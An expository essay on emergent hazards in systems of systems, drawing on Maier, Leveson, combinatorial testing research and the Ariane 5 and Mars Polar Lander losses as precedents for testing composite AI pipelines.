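# Emergent hazards in systems of systems as a precedent for AI pipelines

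## Systems of systems and emergent hazards

A system of systems is a set of systems that different parties run and manage independently, and that together do something none of them does alone. The usual example is an air defense network. Its radars, missile batteries and command posts (the constituent systems) each work on their own, and when connected they can defend a whole region. Connecting them can also create hazards, which safety engineers define as system states that lead to a loss under some conditions in the system's surroundings. An emergent hazard exists only because the parts are connected, so an inspector could study each radar and each battery separately without finding it.

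Engineers in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and defense have worked on such hazards for decades. AI developers now face them too, because many of their products are composite AI pipelines, meaning one or more AI models connected to each other, to software tools or to data sources to carry out a task. The integrator is the party that assembles the parts and is responsible for the behavior of the whole. Integrators usually have plenty of evidence about the parts but rather little about the whole. Engineers have long asked how far the first kind of evidence can substitute for the second, and their answers have differed by field.

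### What counts as a system of systems

Taken literally, "system of systems" covers almost everything, even a personal computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are all systems too. Maier (1998) made this point in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* and proposed two criteria to pick out systems with design problems of their own. Operational independence means that the constituent systems can still do useful work if the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that, in practice, separate parties acquire the constituent systems and keep running them, at least partly for their own purposes.

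Size, complexity and distance don't matter under this definition, although earlier writers relied on them. An air defense network aboard a single warship can be a system of systems if its elements keep some independence of command. A network spread over hundreds of square miles is an ordinary system if one body buys and runs all of it and has removed whatever would let the elements work alone. A missile is also an ordinary system, because nobody has a use for its motor or sensor alone.

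The International Space Station, still in development when Maier wrote, fell in between. Different national agencies were developing its components, but most components could do little by themselves, and the rest of the station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit. The organization in charge of the station had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all. Maier thought this mismatch was one source of the station's problems.

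The designer of a system of systems may control none of the constituent systems and be able to design only the interfaces between them, such as message formats, protocols and command procedures. Maier repeats an older rule of thumb that the designer's greatest leverage is at the interfaces and that "the greatest dangers are also at the interfaces."

How much an integrator can compel varies a good deal. Maier distinguished three kinds of system of systems by the strength of central authority, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008), writing about US defense programs, added the "acknowledged" kind. From strongest to weakest authority, the four are:

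- Directed: a central body builds and manages the whole for set purposes, and the constituents normally subordinate their own work to it. Most air defense networks are like this.
- Acknowledged: the whole has its own objectives, manager and funding, but the constituents keep their own management and funding as well. The US ballistic missile defense system is an example.
- Collaborative: a central organization exists but cannot force anyone to comply. On the Internet, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes standards it has no power to enforce, and what enforcement there is comes from large service providers, who can refuse to carry traffic.
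- Virtual: there is no central authority and no agreed purpose, as with the World Wide Web or a national economy.

In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, the software engineer Sommerville argues that no system of systems is truly "directed", because management always involves negotiation and no organization really has the authority the term implies. He would instead classify systems of systems by how the parties govern them. His claim may be too strong for an army, but he is right to worry, as Maier did, that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably come. In Sommerville's example of a loose coalition, the manager of a data feed would not change its format without telling the other members. However, nothing formal obliges the manager to tell them.

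### Safety is different from reliability

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) says that a system made of reliable parts is not necessarily safe, and calls the belief that it is one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering. Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

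A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the neighborhood. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks may delay trains every week, which makes it unreliable, but it is safe because the trains stop. Improving one property can even worsen the other. In Leveson's example, a stronger tank fails less often, but the pressure inside is higher when it does burst, so the damage may be worse.

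In Leveson's sense, a part has failed only if it did not meet its specification. A system can therefore cause a loss even when none of its parts failed, because the parts were unsafe in combination. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Making the same parts more reliable would not prevent it.

Britain's railways experienced a mild emergent failure in 2019, with disruption around London's Victoria and London Bridge stations. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, found that no component failed by its own criteria. Backup systems did not engage, and a key reason was that the power system never failed critically, so the constituent systems got no signal strong enough to start corrective action. A worse power failure might have caused less disruption. They also observe that a component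 can be safe in one system and unsafe in another, so its safety can't be judged without knowing where it will be used.

An emergent hazard does not always lead to a component interaction accident, because an ordinary fault can also trigger it. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, describe a quarry where a central server directs a fleet of driverless haulers and a human operator can ask to take over a single hauler by remote control. To hand it over, the server sends the hauler a message to switch modes. If that message goes out by mistake, the hauler can be moving with nothing controlling it. This hazard comes from sharing control, and a hauler with only one controller would not have it. Yet the trigger could be a software fault or a transmission error.

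### What a test of the parts can show

Component tests, integration tests and certification are three recurring kinds of evidence. A component test checks whether one part, run by itself, meets its specification. An integration test checks whether parts run together exchange data and act on it as their designers intended. Certification is a formal judgment, usually by a regulator or another outside body, that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. It is meant to let people rely on the product without repeating the tests.

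Software testers split this up more finely. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, a study page for a testing qualification, lists five levels: component testing, component integration testing, system testing, system integration testing (which joins one system to others) and acceptance testing. In sequential projects, passing one level is often one of the conditions for starting the next. Each level covers only the connections someone chose to make for the test.

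In a hypothetical example, a company gives its staff an assistant made up of a language model, a tool that reads the customer database, and a tool that posts text to a public support forum. In component tests, the database tool returns the right record and only to staff who may see it, the posting tool publishes exactly the text it receives, and the model follows instructions and writes clearly. An employee then asks the assistant to look into a customer's billing error and ask about it on the forum. The model uses the database tool to retrieve the customer's name, address and payment history, includes them in a description of the problem, and passes that to the posting tool. The customer's private records become public even though every component met its specification.

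Testing the components in pairs would not have caught this. When only the database tool is connected to the model, the records go to an employee who is allowed to see them, and when only the posting tool is connected, the model has nothing private to post.

Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, gives the general form of the problem. Write A||B for A and B running together, and ⊢ for "guarantees". Engineers verify that

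A||B ⊢ P and A||C ⊢ Q

and then find that A||B||C does not guarantee P, because something C does affects the interaction of A and B in a way nobody thought about. In the assistant, A is the model, B the database tool and C the posting tool, and P is the property that customer records stay inside the company. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, gives this as the reason why the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

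### Counting the combinations

Testing every combination of tools would take an integrator a long time, because the number of combinations grows quickly. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to choose k tools from n, so fifty tools give 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. At one minute per test, the sets of four alone would take about 160 days of continuous testing.

The count of 230,300 tests leaves out almost everything that varies in practice. Four tools can run in 24 orders, which raises the count to about 5.5 million. If each tool also has three settings, it rises to about 448 million. A new version of a single tool means retesting all 18,424 sets of four that contain it, and a fifty-first tool adds 19,600 new sets.

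A good reply to this comes from combinatorial testing, a branch of software engineering. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions must coincide to trigger a fault. In an example from Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), a device failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. Because the fault needs both conditions, testing each setting separately can miss it, but testing every pair of settings will find it.

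In 2004, Kuhn and two co-authors found that a few conditions are enough to trigger software failures. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early Mozilla browser and Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) call this pattern the interaction rule: one or two parameters cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Later work extended the evidence to thousands of failure reports, and NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum of six variables for "all, or nearly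 all" of them.

This helps because one test covers many combinations at once. Suppose a device has twenty inputs with ten possible values each. Testing it exhaustively would take 10²⁰ tests. Each test sets all twenty inputs, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 4,845 groups of four inputs. A group of four has 10⁴ combinations, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 might be enough in practice. To cover every pair, an existing tool needed only 180. The same arithmetic makes testing the fifty tools much more manageable. If each tool is either on or off, covering every set of four takes at least 2⁴, or 16, tests, though the real number would be some multiple of that. In one test with 25 tools switched on, all four tools are on in 12,650 of the 230,300 sets of four.

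The finding has limits, most of them acknowledged in the 2004 paper. Testers cannot know in advance how many conditions it will take to trigger the worst fault in a new system, so they have to extrapolate from the record of similar software. The method suits inputs with a few discrete values. For continuous inputs, testers must sort the values into classes and assume that the software treats every value in a class alike. The method may also work less well for real-time software and for any software whose behavior depends on the order of events.

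The evidence was also fairly thin in 2004. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls came with enough information to count the conditions, and the authors wanted many more studies before anyone applied the rule to other classes of software. The data include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a fault that needs eight conditions at once could be missing because it had not happened yet.

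One of the weaker results concerns interfaces, where the greatest dangers lie according to Maier's rule of thumb. An earlier study tried pairwise testing on the Remote Agent, planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests of all pairs found over 80 percent of the bugs that kept the planner from reaching a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

Testers can still miss a fault that depends on only a few conditions, because tests cover only the values that someone thought to include. Kuhn and colleagues list the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a failure that needed a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor's.

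## Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander: losses without a broken part

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Three and a half years later NASA lost Mars Polar Lander, probably in the last 40 meters of its descent. The investigators' main explanation for each loss involved no broken part.

Neither vehicle was a system of systems by Maier's criteria, since each had a single program that controlled its design and could have changed any part. Emergent hazards still arose in both programs because one group of engineers built a part that was safe only under a condition that another group's work did not meet.

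### How Ariane flight 501 failed

*ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out the rocket's orientation and motion. It sends this data to the main computer, which steers by swiveling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, so that the main computer could switch over if the active one failed.

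Engineers took the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including its software. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which was north. The calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still on the pad, but on Ariane 4 the software kept running it for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers halt a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation, so the function had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

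Once a rocket is moving, the alignment function treats the movement as sensor error. One of its results, the horizontal bias, grows with the rocket's horizontal velocity. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, writes in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the software stored this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the horizontal bias stayed well inside this range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the maximum about ten seconds before the function was due to stop.

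The rocket was lost within about two and a half seconds. Counting from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, which came some seven seconds before lift-off:

- At 36.7 seconds the conversion failed in the standby unit, and its computer shut down.
- The active unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The board's findings give a gap of about 50 milliseconds, and Le Lann gives 72.
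- The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data.
- The main computer swiveled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
- At 39 seconds the rocket, now at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, broke up and triggered its self-destruct system.

The evidence for this sequence is very strong. Searchers recovered both inertial units from the debris, and investigators read their memories. Engineers then ran the unit's software on the ground with the actual flight trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

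### Why the units shut down

Programmers can protect a conversion by making the software handle a value that is too large. This takes processing time, and the unit's computer was meant to use no more than 80 percent of its capacity. Engineers therefore checked which operations could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

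That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4 but wrong for Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze the unprotected variables. It also found no reference in the source code to a justification for leaving them unprotected, which made the assumption hard for an outside reviewer to notice. Partners at several levels of the contract had agreed to the decision, so it was not one programmer's oversight.

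An overflow in a useless calculation destroyed the rocket because of how the specification required the unit to handle exceptions (errors that a program detects while running). After any exception, the unit had to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor. It could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown is too difficult.

The rule makes sense for random hardware faults, since a unit with a damaged chip should stop and let the healthy one take over. Lions and his colleagues traced the rule to the Ariane program's habit of planning only for such faults and presuming software correct until someone showed otherwise. They recommended the opposite presumption. They also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error, which seems right here because the error came from a function the flight no longer needed.

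### Why the second unit did not help

Simple probability shows what duplication can and can't do. Let p be the chance that one unit suffers a random hardware failure during the flight, and assume that such failures are independent. Let q be the chance that the flight triggers a fault in the software that both units share. The chance of losing both is then

q + (1 − q)p²

If p is one in a thousand, p² is one in a million, which is why engineers duplicate equipment. Adding a third identical unit would turn p² into p³ but would not change q. On flight 501, q was effectively 1 because both units ran the same software and measured the same trajectory, so any velocity that stopped one would stop the other.

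Le Lann thought the board had missed this weakness when it described the rocket as having considerable redundancy. That is a little unfair, because the board did observe that losing a software function is hazardous when the same software runs in both units. But Le Lann went further, arguing that engineers who rely on identical copies must prove that the design contains no shared fault or else use copies that differ in design.

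Having a second team write separate software for the standby unit might not have prevented the loss either. The specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so that team, working from the same specification, might well have picked a range that suited Ariane 4 too. Separate designs protect against mistakes that one team makes alone, but are much less useful when the mistake is in the specification both teams use.

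### Why testing missed the fault

Ariane 5's engineers tested at successive levels, from single pieces of equipment up to the whole flight control system, and used each level to check what they could not check at the one before. This is efficient, but something can go untested if people at one level wrongly believe that another level has covered it.

At the equipment level, testers subjected the inertial unit to environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but testers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed simulated accelerometer signals into it. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. It explained that nobody ran one because the partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification,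 so a tester who checked the unit against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

The other main chance to catch the fault came at a facility where engineers simulated many complete flights. In these closed-loop simulations, the main computer's commands changed the simulated flight, which changed the sensor readings the computer received. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The models supplied the readings a working unit would send, so the faulty conversion never ran. Engineers connected the real units in some other tests, but those covered only electrical compatibility and basic communication.

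The original plan was to include the real units in the closed loop. Engineers dropped the idea in 1992 for reasons that the board accepted as technically valid. But the board objected that a system test should check the whole system for its particular use, as well as the interfaces. It saw a definite risk in treating the unit as proven because it had passed its own tests and flown on Ariane 4. The board said engineers can reasonably replace a part with a simulator, but only after checking carefully that earlier tests have covered the part completely.

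The board also wanted the makers of every mission-critical device to declare the limits on its use that result from how they built it. Avionics engineers call the declared range a usage domain. For the inertial unit, the makers would have stated the largest horizontal bias it could handle, and an engineer could then have compared that limit with the planned trajectory.

The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the changes the agency planned in response. Engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down on a fault, and test the unit's electronics with real trajectories. Successive levels of testing would deliberately overlap. Equipment teams would report how their units behaved, including when they failed, and system teams would tell them how the rocket would use the units in flight.

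### Whether software was to blame

The board formally concluded that specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software caused the loss of guidance data. Le Lann disagreed, arguing that the faults lay in system engineering, by which he meant the work of turning the whole mission's needs into a complete specification for each part.

Le Lann's best argument is that the programmers could not have known how large the horizontal bias would get. It depends on the rocket's velocity, so its range follows from physics and the flight plan. Programmers can choose the range of a variable that exists only inside a program, but they cannot work out how fast a future rocket will fly. Someone responsible for the whole vehicle has to supply that figure. Le Lann also imagined engineers building the same conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit. The rocket would still have been lost, and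 he thought the board would then have blamed a hardware design error. In his view, the software was correct for the specification its programmers had, but that specification was incomplete.

Le Lann's argument about the cause is persuasive, but he exaggerates how much he disagrees with the board. Lions and his colleagues criticized the missing trajectory data, the reviews, the system tests and how the partners worked together, all of which are matters of system engineering. They also asked for clearer authority and simpler interfaces between the partners.

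Le Lann's remedy is more debatable. He wanted engineers to prove, before anyone built the parts, that correctly built parts would together solve the original problem. He claimed that integration work would then vanish in theory and become much simpler in practice. His own research group had developed a method of this kind, so he had a stake in the claim. A proof also depends on its assumptions. It would have caught the Ariane fault if someone had been required to state the range of horizontal velocities and had used Ariane 5's figures. Le Lann thinks his method would make engineers state such a range, and it probably would have done so for this variable. It is much harder to establish whether the method would identify every condition that matters.

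### How Mars Polar Lander was probably lost

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed Mars Polar Lander, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999, stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and was never heard from again. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) named early shutdown of the descent engines as the most probable cause.

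Early shutdown is unproven as the cause, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. To save money, the project had funded only features that directly helped the lander reach the surface safely, so it left out descent telemetry. The evidence for early shutdown comes from the software's logic and ground tests.

Mars Polar Lander had three legs, which unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters while it was still on its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg was supposed to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so it was designed to stop them as soon as any one sensor signaled contact.

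Unfolding a leg could also set off its sensor for a moment. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown after two consecutive positive readings. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a signal lasting d milliseconds, with d between 10 and 20, the chance of two positives is (d − 10)/10 if the readings fall at random relative to the signal. A 16-millisecond signal would therefore have a 60 percent chance.

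Tests on the lander's own legs and on a development model produced false signals with mean durations of 5 to 33 milliseconds. Because repeated use might have changed the development model's legs, engineers also deployed the legs of a lander built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The three false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. The JPL Special Review Board concluded that one leg in the first test and two in the second would have triggered a shutdown, which required a signal from only one leg.

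The engines would not have stopped at once, since the software could not issue the command until the radar detected an altitude of 40 meters. The error happened in these steps:

1. A leg unfolded, and two positive readings in a row led the software to record a touchdown for that leg.
2. The false signal ended, but the software did not erase the record.
3. About a minute later, at 40 meters, the software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were still signaling contact. The sensor was quiet by then and passed.
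4. The software now had a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shut off the engines.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 meters per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4. A sensor stuck permanently on would have done no harm, because the check at 40 meters would have excluded it. The milder fault was more dangerous, as in the London rail disruption of 2019. Engineers corrected the software for the 2001 lander by adding one line that reset the record.

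### How the warning got lost

Engineers already knew that the sensors gave false signals, and the system requirements contained a rule that should have dealt with them. The software was not to use touchdown data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a height engineers later changed to 40 meters. Engineers wrote this rule to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but they did not write that reason down.

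Under another requirement, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. Each requirement was sensible, but together they allowed a programmer to write software that collected readings early, stored the result and waited until 40 meters to act on it.

The software specification left out the system requirements' rule about when to use the data, so no unit or system test checked it. Testers simulated a sensor that was stuck on, and the software handled it correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. The testers did not simulate a sensor that switched on briefly and then off.

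The project had several other chances to find the problem:

- On 16 June 1997 a test of leg deployment showed signs of the false signal. Programmers and engineers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without considering it. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, did not attend.
- On 4 June 1998 technicians deployed the legs on the spacecraft with the touchdown software running. An error in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring of the sensors, so no signal got through. The technicians fixed the wiring and confirmed that pushing up on the footpads now registered as a touchdown, but nobody repeated the deployment.
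- Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

The 1998 test is perhaps the most frustrating of these. The footpad test showed that the repaired sensors worked, but only repeating the full deployment test would have combined working sensors, moving legs and the real software. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) advises engineers to rerun tests after correcting a deficiency unless they have a clear reason not to.

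The JPL Special Review Board blamed some of the poor communication on working conditions. NASA had asked for the lander at roughly half the cost of an earlier Mars mission. Many development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and several key technical areas had only one person each. The board rated the tests of the legs, their deployment and the lander's ability to survive a drop as adequate, but found the test of the touchdown sensing system, which depended on legs, sensors and software together, inadequate.

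An engineer eventually found the flaw by accident. While testing the 2001 lander, he pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed his mistake and let go. To his surprise, the engines later received the command to shut down.

### How sure the investigators could be

The board called the evidence for its explanation compelling. The ground tests support it strongly, since most of the false signals lasted long enough for the software to register them as a touchdown. But the explanation applies only if the lander was still working when it reached 40 meters. Six other failures remained plausible, including loss of control during the descent, damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid, and a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive.

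NASA's Mars Program Independent Assessment Team also named early engine shutdown as the most probable cause. This adds little confidence, because the team referred to the same report for the reviews, analyses and tests behind that conclusion. The investigators did establish that the lander carried a serious flaw that its test program had missed, and the flaw would be just as instructive if something else had destroyed the lander first.

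### The assumptions nobody passed on

On Ariane 5, the unstated assumption was that horizontal velocity would stay low enough to fit in a 16-bit number during the first 40 seconds of flight. The inertial unit's engineers had decided that the value needed no protection against overflow, while the flight planners had the new trajectory. The specification should have included both, but the partners had agreed to leave out the trajectory.

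The Mars Polar Lander software treated two positive readings in a row as contact with the ground. People who had seen the leg tests had evidence against this. The review board thought they may not have told the software and systems engineers in time, and that the software engineers may not have explained how they stored the readings. It also suggested that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have dismissed them, believing the 40-meter rule already solved the problem.

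Declared limits could have helped in both cases, because somebody on each project already knew the relevant fact or could have worked it out. But they help only if the maker of a part recognizes which facts will matter to others, and someone responsible for the whole system compares the declared limits with the planned use. That comparison is easy to neglect when a part has a good record, as the inertial unit did.

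### Whether any component failed

No component failed on flight 501 by Leveson's standard, which judges a part against its specification. The inertial units detected an exception and shut down as their specification required, and the inquiry board described them as healthy at the time.

One can reasonably object to saying that no component failed. If the partners had put Ariane 5's trajectory into the specification, the same units on the same flight would have counted as failed. A critic could say that "no component failed" describes only the paperwork, and that anyone can excuse a bad part by pointing to a bad specification. The board itself blamed errors in the software's specification and design, which is closer to ordinary speech.

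The narrow definition is still useful because it indicates which remedies would have worked. More reliable inertial units would still have shut down, and more thorough testing against the existing specification would have confirmed that they met it. The same design had flown successfully on Ariane 4, so what changed was its surroundings. It is therefore fair to say that no component failed on flight 501, but that does not mean the unit was well designed. It kept running an unneeded function in flight and shut down when that function hit an error, a weakness it already had on Ariane 4.

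Mars Polar Lander fits the description less well, even if the board was right about the cause. The sensors' false signals were a known characteristic, so they were not a breakdown. The software followed its own specification but broke the system requirement not to use touchdown data above 40 meters. The board thought a test of that requirement could have exposed the error. Whether the software "failed" depends on whether it is judged against its specification or the system requirement.

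## How emergent behavior is classified and how far it can be predicted

Emergent behavior is any behavior of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact and that no part shows alone. The term covers both wanted and unwanted behavior. Most classifications rank emergent behavior by how hard it is to predict. An engineer who had the new trajectory could have predicted the fault on Ariane 5, but other emergent behavior is much harder to foresee.

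### Degrees of emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguished three kinds, which Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, explains for engineers:

- Nominal emergence means that a property makes sense only for the whole. A gas has pressure, but a single particle does not. Engineers can work such properties out from a static description of the parts.
- Weak emergence means that the behavior follows from the parts, but only a simulation will reveal it.
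- Strong emergence means that nobody could deduce the behavior from the parts, even in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only example.

Maier later proposed a similar scale (simple, weak, strong and "spooky" emergence) based on whether models of the parts reproduce the behavior.

Conway's Game of Life is a standard example of weak emergence. It is a grid of cells that switch on or off each round depending on the state of their neighbors. One small pattern, the glider, reappears every four rounds a little further along a diagonal, although no rule specifies movement. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, looked for shortcuts that would predict the game's large-scale properties. Models built from the small-scale rules predicted them incorrectly. Simple models of the whole grid succeeded, but only after he had fitted them to simulation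 data. Engineers could fit models in the same way to a system that has already run for a while, but this helps less with hazards, because the first data point may be an accident.

In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm classifies emergence by feedback. He gives the most weight to feedback from the whole to its parts, as when a traffic jam slows the cars that make it up.

| Type | Feedback | Can it be predicted? |
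|---|---|---|
| I | None from the whole to its parts | Yes |
| II | From the whole to its parts, positive or negative | In principle, though not in every detail |
| III | Many feedback loops at once | No, or the behavior is chaotic |
| IV | All of these, plus feedback between different systems | Not even in principle |

An advantage of Fromm's scheme is that engineers can often see feedback in a design before anyone builds it. But even when a behavior has a low type, people may not predict it. The Ariane 5 failure, for example, would count as Type I because it ran in one direction, from a number conversion to the engine nozzles.

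Writers also use these labels differently. Holt (2024), an engineer at Boeing, uses "weak emergence" for what designers achieve on purpose, such as an airplane's ability to do things that none of its parts can do alone.

Axelsson prefers to treat emergence as a matter of degree. This seems more useful to engineers. If a simulation would take longer than their deadline allows, or nobody can measure the state of every part, they have to treat the behavior as strongly emergent, regardless of how a philosopher would classify it.

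### Familiar kinds of misbehavior

In 2006 Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, warned that unwanted emergent behavior would increase as software became more complex, interconnected and geographically spread out. According to Rushby, most of Mogul's examples come from operating systems and networks and involve poor or unfair performance rather than outright failure. The kinds Mogul listed include:

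- thrashing, where a system spends its capacity on overhead and gets little useful work done
- unwanted synchronization, where independent parts fall into step and all make demands at the same moment
- oscillation, where the system keeps swinging between states
- deadlock, where parts wait for each other forever
- livelock, where parts keep reacting to each other but make no progress

A sensible rule can lead to thrashing. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe a factory whose sensors send alarm messages and repeat any message that isn't acknowledged in time. If one serious fault sets off many alarms at once, the network slows down and acknowledgments arrive late. The sensors then repeat their messages, which slows the network further.

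### How a deadlock happens

Kopetz and colleagues also work through a deadlock in a seat reservation system. Two locks, one for the money and one for the seats, each let only one process through at a time. Type A processes take the money lock and then the seat lock. Type B processes take them in the opposite order. Either type can run forever without trouble if the other is absent, but together they can get stuck:

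1. A takes the money lock.
2. B takes the seat lock before A asks for it.
3. A asks for the seat lock and waits for B to release it.
4. B asks for the money lock and waits for A to release it.

Testers could easily miss this deadlock. Suppose each process requests its second lock one millisecond after taking its first, and one process of each type starts at a random moment within the same second. They deadlock only if they start less than a millisecond apart, which has a probability of about 0.2 percent. A tester who ran this 100 times would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no deadlock.

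Kopetz and colleagues observe that deadlock is fully explainable but that nobody can predict exactly when it will occur, even in theory. If two processes ask for a lock at the same instant, the hardware may grant it to either one. Safety engineers often don't need that prediction, because knowing that a deadlock is possible is enough to prevent it by design. If every process takes the locks in the same order, this deadlock cannot happen, but everyone who writes a process has to follow that rule.

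Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behavior as expected or unexpected, and as beneficial or detrimental. They see progress as moving detrimental behavior from unexpected to expected. Deadlock, for example, surprised programmers when it first appeared, but they had a full explanation by about 1970, and students now learn how to deal with it.

It hasn't always been possible to explain emergent behavior after the fact. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Six years later analysts still had no conclusive explanation, partly because they lacked a precise record of the order of events and had no access to the trading algorithms. Kopetz and colleagues argue that an independent monitor could have prevented the crash by watching the state of the market and halting trading within a millisecond. This is plausible but hard to verify, since someone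 would have had to decide beforehand which market states were abnormal.

### Three kinds of emergent hazard

The general scales barely cover harm. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, offers a scheme for safety engineers. Redmond argues that connecting systems creates no new kinds of accident, because it adds no new source of energy, but does create new ways for accidents to happen. For example, a destroyer can fire a missile at the wrong target without any outside help, but once an observer aircraft supplies the target's position, an error on the aircraft can also cause that accident. The argument fits weapons better than markets, since the 2010 crash wiped out billions of dollars without a dangerous release of energy.

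Redmond divides emergent hazards into three classes:

- Reconfiguration hazards arise while the set of connected systems is changing. For example, one command center puts an interceptor missile into a maintenance state, and another center takes over without knowing this and tries to launch it.
- Integration hazards arise from joining systems together, and Redmond thinks they are the vast majority. They include interface hazards, where a failure passes from one system to another over a defined connection, and proximity hazards, where one system harms another by some other route, such as stray radio energy. They also include resource hazards, as when too many drones share the same radio bandwidth and some lose contact with their controllers.
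- Interoperability hazards arise when one system interprets a message differently from what the sender meant. A direction of 0 degrees might mean true north to one system and due east to another. Neither system needs to have failed.

### The missile defense analysis

Redmond's method covers only interface hazards. An analyst takes each system separately and lists its inputs, its outputs and the accidents it could cause. The analyst then applies guide words such as "none", "late" and "subtle incorrect" to each input and asks what would follow. For instance, a command center that receives target data with an error it cannot detect will send out wrong data. The analyst also lists which outputs a fault inside the system could affect. Software then joins these causes and effects into chains that end in an accident.

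Redmond tested his program on a simplified model of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System with eleven constituent systems, including destroyers, radars, interceptors and a command center. It found 364 interface hazards. In one, an airborne laser reports the wrong type of target, the command center passes the error on, and a destroyer's missile hits a friendly system. He then added a hypothetical launch detector whose only fault was to report launches that had not happened. The program found 18 more hazards without any change to the models of the other systems.

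This is an advantage for systems of systems, whose members change over time. But the trial showed only that the method can generate a list of hazards, not that the list includes the important ones. Redmond inferred the data from each system's role and acknowledged that it might not match actual performance. Many of the 364 hazards were very similar, and the worst, mistaking a friendly system for a threat, was already known from incidents with Patriot missiles. He did not compare the results with a list drawn up by experts, so the number of hazards the program missed is unknown.

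Faults that need several wrong inputs at once are particularly hard to analyze because there are so many combinations. Ten inputs and ten guide words give 100 single-input cases. Redmond gives 9,000 cases for two inputs and 720,000 for three, but these figures count the same combination again for each order of the inputs. Without the repeats there are 4,500 and 120,000, still far too many for an analyst to go through by hand.

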